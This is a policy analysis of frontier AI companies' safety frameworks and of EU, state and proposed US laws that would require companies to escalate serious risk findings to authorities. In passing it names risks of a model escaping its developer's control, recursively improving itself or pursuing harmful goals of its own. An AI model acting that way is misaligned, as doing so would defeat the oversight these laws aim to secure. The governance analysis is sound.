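Several frameworks let a company take into account what its competitors have already released. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and 40 people a year could get useful help with a pathogen from either one. If one company withdrew its model, the same 40 people could use the other, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero even though 40 people a year still get help.

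Google applies this reasoning to misuse. Its assessors may consider whether another public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards, since a new release is then less likely to add much risk. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft if similar models are no better protected. For models that could automate AI research, Google lists the comparison with other companies' models as a factor in judging security but not in judging deployment safeguards.

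Meta's threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a danger, which excludes a model that merely matches an existing one. OpenAI also has a marginal-risk clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports researchers' concern that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company's safeguards become part of the baseline for the others. It also reports the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors are less careful.

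Neither point justifies keeping the authorities uninformed, though both are right about release. Withholding a model does little good while an equally dangerous one is freely available, and a company that always waits for its competitors will seldom improve anything. But a government that learned of the 40 people could act against both companies at once, which neither company can do. A company that relies on a competitor's weak safeguards has also found a danger in the competitor's product, and the authority should hear about that too.

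Anthropic attaches more conditions than Google does. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a real check on the executives, but it remains inside the company's own structure, and Anthropic may still proceed with a risk it considers high.

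### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That promise was in the first version of its policy, from September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

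Anthropic (2026) removed the unilateral commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic hopes to follow these recommendations but, according to version 3.4, "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

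Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which mitigations would then be sufficient.

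Anthropic keeps a narrower promise in an appendix. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom be met. In the same appendix, Anthropic commits to match competitors that can show they are following the industry-wide recommendations.

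In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company can. The old promise to pause mattered because it applied when pausing would be expensive and executives might prefer not to.

Critics have treated the change as evidence that the company cannot be trusted to restrain itself. In November 2026 the signatories of a public statement, including Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported that month. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that Anthropic is racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic helps to set the pace of development, it cannot treat the race as something its competitors impose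 on it.

That reply weakens Anthropic's argument but does not defeat it, because a pause by one company could still let a less careful one take the lead. The argument does not justify telling government less, however. In Version 2.2, Anthropic committed to notifying a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. The notice was more about capability than residual risk, and Anthropic did not have to wait for an answer, but the recipient was at least a government. The current procedure for Risk Reports has no such step, although a confidential notice would not make the company fall behind its rivals.

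Anthropic's reasoning supports an outside authority, because a company that says it cannot reasonably stop alone has good reason to want a body that can also stop its competitors. Version 3.4 suggests that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### How one study scored the frameworks

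*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of what companies' safety frameworks promise. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gives supporting quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each score. The criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

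Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers accept that low scores are natural in a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the best practices combined would have earned 75 percent. Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25, Amazon 21, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies can't use a lack of know-how as an excuse for not having them.

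No company scored above 50 percent for committing to halt when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. An authority enforcing an escalation duty would struggle to show that a company should have come forward if the company had never stated its risk tolerance, and it would have little evidence to contradict the company without independent findings.

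xAI and Google revised their frameworks during the research, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI said it would immediately notify law enforcement in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Version 2.0 of Google's framework defined one threshold partly by AI progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 replaced this figure with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also introduced the comparison with competitors' models.

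Some later changes strengthen the commitments. In its June 2026 text, xAI says it will give authorities a copy of its incident report within the legal deadline. This is firmer than "may", but it applies only where the law already requires a report. Anthropic now says outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their concerns freely, apart from confidential information, which partly provides the non-interference the study looked for.

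The scores measure published promises, and a company with a vague framework may be more careful in practice than one with a detailed framework. The researchers also had to use their own judgement in scoring. Anthropic's leading position needs particular caution, because its scores are based on the policy it replaced in February 2026, and the commitment is no longer in place. According to the revised study, Anthropic gave extensive public reasons for its change, unlike xAI and Google, which makes the decision easier to criticise.

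### Outside evaluators and a delayed training run

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

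Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their conclusions, and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they assess.

Evaluators with this access are much more likely than a government office to notice when staff disagree about a risk, or when a test result in a draft is missing from the final report. But they still need the company's invitation. If METR concluded that a risk was serious and Anthropic disagreed, METR could say so publicly, within its duties of confidentiality, but it would have no legal power to delay a release. An escalation duty could make good use of evaluators by requiring the company to refer a case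 when evaluators disagree with the company's finding.

Anthropic's six-week training delay went further than a change in who sees the evidence, because it slowed the company's work. The company wanted to improve security and alignment before training starts in January 2027, and it continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes.

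The 14-day wait resembles a standstill, and it applies to internal use, which most standstills in other fields don't need to cover. But no outside body has to give a view before the wait ends. Anthropic can also shorten or abandon the wait if a competitor gets ahead, which is when a legal standstill would matter most.

The training delay probably had little effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate gives some support to Anthropic's view that one company can't slow the field by itself. It is weaker evidence about whether the weeks of delay were worthwhile, since Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its own next model safer.

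In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic said that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research, and it plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework and the company's next model both stay on schedule, Anthropic will publish the framework in the same month that it starts training the model.

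## What AI laws and bills require

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary, but a legal duty is harder to drop. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and by December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it. For anyone drafting or auditing an escalation duty, the most relevant part of each text is what it requires when the company itself concludes that a serious risk remains, which could be to tell an authority, wait for an answer, or stop.

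Under nearly all of these texts, officials receive some routine information about risk. This is easy to mistake for an escalation duty, but routine reports follow a fixed schedule whatever the company finds, while an escalation duty would set a deadline that runs from the date of the finding. For example, if a company must send a summary of its risks every three months, its staff find a serious risk on 3 January, and the next summary is due on 31 March, officials learn of the risk 87 days after the company does.

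| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must the company tell anyone about its finding? | Must it wait? | Must it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, but signing the code is voluntary | Through an updated report, if the model is already on the market | No | Yes, if it signed the code |
| California, New York and Illinois acts | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In routine disclosures | No | Only if its own framework says so |
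| White House accord | Voluntary | No published duty | Apparently, for White House agreement | No published duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | In routine disclosures; a verifier must refer an imminent risk | Only under an emergency order | Only under an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | It must seek approval whatever it finds | Yes | If it doesn't get approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test the model whatever the company finds | Yes, for the tests | If the Commerce Secretary blocks release |

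### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose AI for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, so the EU rules can cover models that SB 53 does not. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will, regardless of the model's safety test results.

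Article 55 then requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The article has no instruction for a company that has done all this and still finds the risk too high. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, does have one. Meta declined to sign the code. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

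Under the code, a company sets out in advance how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It usually does this by setting measurable levels of capability, and it allows a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them by adding safeguards and reassess them before continuing, and withhold, restrict or recall the model if necessary. The imagined company with the pathogen problem would have to stop. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself, much as it does under its own safety framework.

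The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has no role in that decision. Signatories send it their frameworks within five business days of adopting them. By the time a model goes on the market, they also send a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version first. In the pathogen case, the report is never due because the company doesn't release the model. The AI Office would know from the earlier notice that a large model existed, but might not learn that it was dangerous.

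The code goes further for a model already on the market. If the company has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, it must update the report and send the new version to the AI Office. This duty does start with a bad finding, but its weakness is that the five-business-day deadline for sending the report starts only when the company finishes updating it.

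Serious incidents must be reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act defines them by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so an alarming test result does not count. Real incidents may also go unreported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach in June of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain this.

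Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. This power is close to a veto. A small addition to European law would make it part of an escalation duty, by requiring a signatory that stops under the code to tell the AI Office that it has stopped and why.

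### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release or extensive internal use. The Act sets no standard for that decision. If the framework promises to stop, the company must keep the promise or risk a penalty. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could remove the promise on the 1st of the month, release the model on the 2nd and explain the change on the 30th. This would embarrass a company with a reputation for caution, which gives some protection, but not legal protection.

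The company would eventually report its finding to the state in its quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The state still has to decide how to run the system, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. For instance, the Office could invite companies to send it serious findings immediately, although the Act does not require them to.

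New York came closer to requiring developers to stop. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and the final version omits the ban. It follows SB 53 in most respects, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

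New York deleted the ban without replacing it. The ban did not provide for anyone outside the company to judge whether a risk was unreasonable before the model was in use, so a company that believed its risk was reasonable could have released the model and argued about it afterwards. Mandatory outside consultation would have been a useful addition to the ban.

Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. GRIP's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest framework of its kind in the country. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them all as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties let officials see what a company has planned, what it has assessed and what has gone wrong, but none requires the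 company to wait while someone considers a finding.

### The White House accord and the SI Force

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the Trump administration's early AI policy focused on beating China and removing regulation it considered burdensome. The administration's approach to frontier models changed during 2026. On 1 June the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and the next day OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

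A second order followed on 29 September, along with an accord between the White House and the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. President Trump then formed the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force, after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the SI Force had adopted a charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

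The accord contained four commitments without dates. In early December the SI Force agreed deadlines with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

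These pledges are voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, and the pledges set no date for finishing the audit. The published list also includes no procedure for when an auditor finds a serious risk. The auditor could tell the company, and perhaps the board committee, but the pledges don't require anyone to tell the SI Force or to hold back a model while the SI Force decides what to do. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

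### Whether a release now needs approval

In practice, a company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States may already need the White House's agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It mentions this only in passing, and does not describe how approval works or name a model that the government has refused. The voluntary reviews and the remarks at the September launch suggest a looser arrangement.

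The two accounts are compatible, because a review can be legally voluntary while companies treat it as compulsory. The same government buys their products, controls chip exports and could support harsher legislation. No statute appears to require a federal licence to release a model, but a sensible company would still be unlikely to release one over the objections of the director of national intelligence.

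The distinction matters to an auditor because an informal approval has no published standard, so a company can't know which risks the officials consider too high. It also has no deadline for an answer and no obvious route of appeal, and outsiders can't establish whether the company disclosed its worst findings. Police Scotland's regular contact with its data protection regulator had much the same defects, even though that regulator had a statute to cite.

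Unlike the state laws, informal approval can delay a model before customers have it. But a later administration could abandon the practice without repealing anything, and the current one could apply it more strictly to one company than to another.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925, was the first bill to include a mandatory referral. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July.

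The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 in many ways. Large developers would have to publish a framework, comply with it and send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal risks every three months. They could follow a different schedule only if the department agreed, whereas in California they need only announce it. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. A developer that found a serious residual risk in its own tests would not have to make a special report.

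Under the bill, an independent verification organisation would make the referral. Each very large developer must hire one that is licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer counts as very large if it and its affiliates took more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before officials read it.

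If the verifier finds that a model's safeguards fall short "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers whether to issue an emergency order.

Less urgent findings go through a slower process. If new tests show that safeguards the verifier previously judged adequate no longer are, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The developer's response and the verifier's judgment must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The developer may keep the model on the market throughout this process.

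The bill handles several parts of a referral well. The verifier has a right to unredacted records and access to staff. It can lose its licence if it fails in its duties, or if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected and it did not raise the problem. It is immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed. A verifier would therefore risk more by missing a danger than by reporting one.

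However, the developer, which learns of the danger first, has no duty to report it unprompted. It must give the verifier access "upon request", so it can keep a worrying test result to itself until the verifier asks for it. The 72 hours also start only when the verifier makes its determination. If the developer has the result on 1 June, and the verifier sees it on 20 June and makes its determination on 30 June, a referral on 3 July is on time. A short addition would close most of this gap by requiring the developer to send the verifier any finding of serious residual risk within a day or two of writing it down.

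### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping with a weapon or escaping the developer's control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

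Read literally, this definition of "imminent" requires the risk to be present now, but the harm may be years away. If customers are using a model today that has a material chance of helping someone make a pathogen next year, the risk is present. A verifier who followed the definition would have to refer that model if its safeguards were inadequate. But most people use "imminent" to mean "about to happen". A verifier who read it that way would refer almost nothing, because safety tests seldom show that an attack is days away. A law could avoid this ambiguity by dropping "imminent" from the verifier's duty and keeping it as a condition for the emergency order.

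The test for adequate safeguards is also unusual. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits a year, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities would not normally accept a chance that high just because electricity and flights are valuable. Optimistic estimates of the benefits also make the test easier to pass, and benefits are at least as hard to estimate as risks.

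The definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model's output if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but it couldn't so easily cite a competitor's equally dangerous chatbot. This would limit the argument in some companies' frameworks that a rival's weak safeguards make their own release less harmful.

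The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. With the threshold there, Anthropic could be large enough to need a verifier while many of its models fell outside the duty to refer. If training continues to become more efficient, more models will fall below the threshold, which the bill lets the Under Secretary raise but not lower.

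### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. The Secretary would not need a referral, which would avoid the problem the FDA had when it waited for an ethics committee to send it a case. Orders would come in two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and catastrophic | A written finding with reasons, made while a provisional order is in effect |
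| The developer's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | An expedited hearing, if the developer applies for one |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Review in court | Only constitutional claims until there is a final order | The federal district court in Washington |

The two stages together could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not escape an order by fine-tuning and renaming the model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

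The timetable is tight for the government. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days to issue the final order before the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the bill allows a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different, and without a second provisional order there can be no final order. A delay inside the department could therefore put a dangerous model back on the market. By contrast, an American clinical trial on hold stays suspended until the FDA answers.

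The developer has no duty to wait for the Secretary to act, so it could release a model the day after the verifier refers it. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to acknowledge or respond to a referral. An automatic pause on release for a week or two after each referral would fix this with little disruption, because referrals should be rare.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. If the White House does now approve releases informally, the bill would replace part of that power with written findings, hearings and courts. Companies would have much more certainty, but the government could no longer quietly hold up a model while it looked for evidence.

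The emergency powers have no delayed start date, but the duty to refer might not operate until about a year and a half after enactment. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

The July version of the bill would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as laws the bill would override. A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, but the July text set no end date.

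### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE

Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor. The new category matters for internal use because a system that improves itself may be most dangerous before the company has released anything. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

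The revised FRONTIER Act is one of three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they rely on someone finding a problem. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and still depends on independent verifiers.

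Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under such a licensing system, the company's own risk finding is only evidence in its application. A company could not avoid review by rating a risk "moderate", though the rating might help it win approval. The Act also uses independent verification organisations, so reviewers would not have to rely on the company's word.

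The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

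Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which they reasonably call a very long wait given the pace of AI. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so during those months the government could stop a model but would have few of the evaluators it needed to decide which one to stop. A duty on companies to report their own serious findings could apply from the first day, because it would require only an office that can receive and protect the reports, not new inspectors.

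Another approach, which senators were considering in September, would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Secretary would have to know when to ask, and a company that had found a problem could stay silent until asked. In November, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

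None of the federal bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Reintroducing a bill gives drafters a chance to add the missing provisions.

### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic's proposals for federal law differ most on when the government could act. Its June 2026 policy framework set out options for the agency's powers. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed findings, including the developer's own.

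Unlike the state laws, that option gives a company's internal assessment direct legal effect. It protects companies from arbitrary intervention, because officials cannot act against a model merely because they feel uneasy about it. But where the developer's finding is the only one available, the agency can do nothing until the company writes it down. The option would work much better if it also penalized concealing a finding and gave outside evaluators' findings equal weight.

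In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the draft did not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

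The criticism of the court requirement seems right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision at a hearing within weeks, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to build its case while the model remained available and the company held much of the evidence. The lack of licensing also matters, because the threat of losing a licence gives a verifier under the FRONTIER Act a strong reason to speak up. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

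Amodei's November principles, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are considerably stronger. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. They would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic's experiment with such a wait lasts 14 days.

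The longer wait would give an authority time to examine a model when its developer has most to gain from using it. Because the wait would depend on how much stronger the model is, a company could not avoid it by recording a milder risk. Someone would still have to decide how large an advance makes a model "much stronger", and the developer will usually have the first test results.

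## Deciding which finding starts the duty

A model's capabilities would trigger the wait Amodei proposes, while a verifier's view of the risk triggers a referral under the FRONTIER Act. A drafter could also tie an escalation duty to a failed safeguard or to the developer's inability to rule out a danger. The choice of trigger largely determines how many models reach the authority.

### Capability, residual risk, failed safeguards and doubt

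A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, regardless of its safeguards. A developer can't avoid the trigger by overrating those safeguards, and an outsider can repeat the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a trigger for cyberattacks. A model would meet it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, so GPT-5.5's results led to extra safeguards. Anthropic's framework had none, so Mythos Preview's stronger result had no formal consequence, although Anthropic withheld the model from public use.

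The drawback of a trigger based only on capability is that capabilities soon become common. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a warning line for hazardous biological knowledge that combined experts' scores with a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. Most of the models tested were over the line, which the paper interpreted as a sign that such knowledge was widely accessible and safeguards were insufficient. A trigger based only on capability would ignore refusal rates, so it would require developers to consult the authority even about well-protected models.

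Residual risk is closer to what the authority needs to know. Anthropic (2026) drafted a usable trigger of this kind in its June 2026 policy proposal, covering models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". This wording avoids the ambiguity in Article 36 of the GDPR, and "active" excludes safeguards that a company has only planned or has switched off. The proposal doesn't define how large a "significant" risk is.

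A trigger based on failed safeguards does not require an estimate of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. A residual-risk trigger might therefore never have applied. A safeguard trigger would have applied on the day Anthropic found the gap, and the authority could have asked other developers to look for the same fault. On its own, a safeguard trigger would miss a company that had every required safeguard but whose model was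 too dangerous for those safeguards to be enough.

Companies already act on doubt in some cases. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. A legal duty based on doubt would also apply when a reviewer finds a company's safety argument inadequate without finding that the risk is high. For example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

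No developer can rule out every danger, so this trigger needs a limit on how much doubt counts. The most workable arrangement is probably to use capability to decide which models need a full assessment, and to require consultation if that assessment finds a serious residual risk, can't determine whether one remains, or relied on a safeguard that fails.

### A number or a judgement

Ratings in words are hard to enforce. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated its four main risks as "very low", "very low but not negligible" (twice), and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, from very low to low. It said the change reflected uncertainty and that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a change from 1 in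 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or a much smaller one, or whether either rating should concern a regulator.

A developer can also easily revise the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic said in April that many models already met this wording if read literally, and that it did not match the risk the company had in mind. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but a duty tied to the framework's current wording would not apply to those models, though it could have under the old wording.

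CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes the same danger in its analysis of the EU code, and says that measurable criteria set in advance stop a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before release. The law itself should set the threshold for an escalation duty, or at least hold the company to the version of its own threshold that was in force when testing began.

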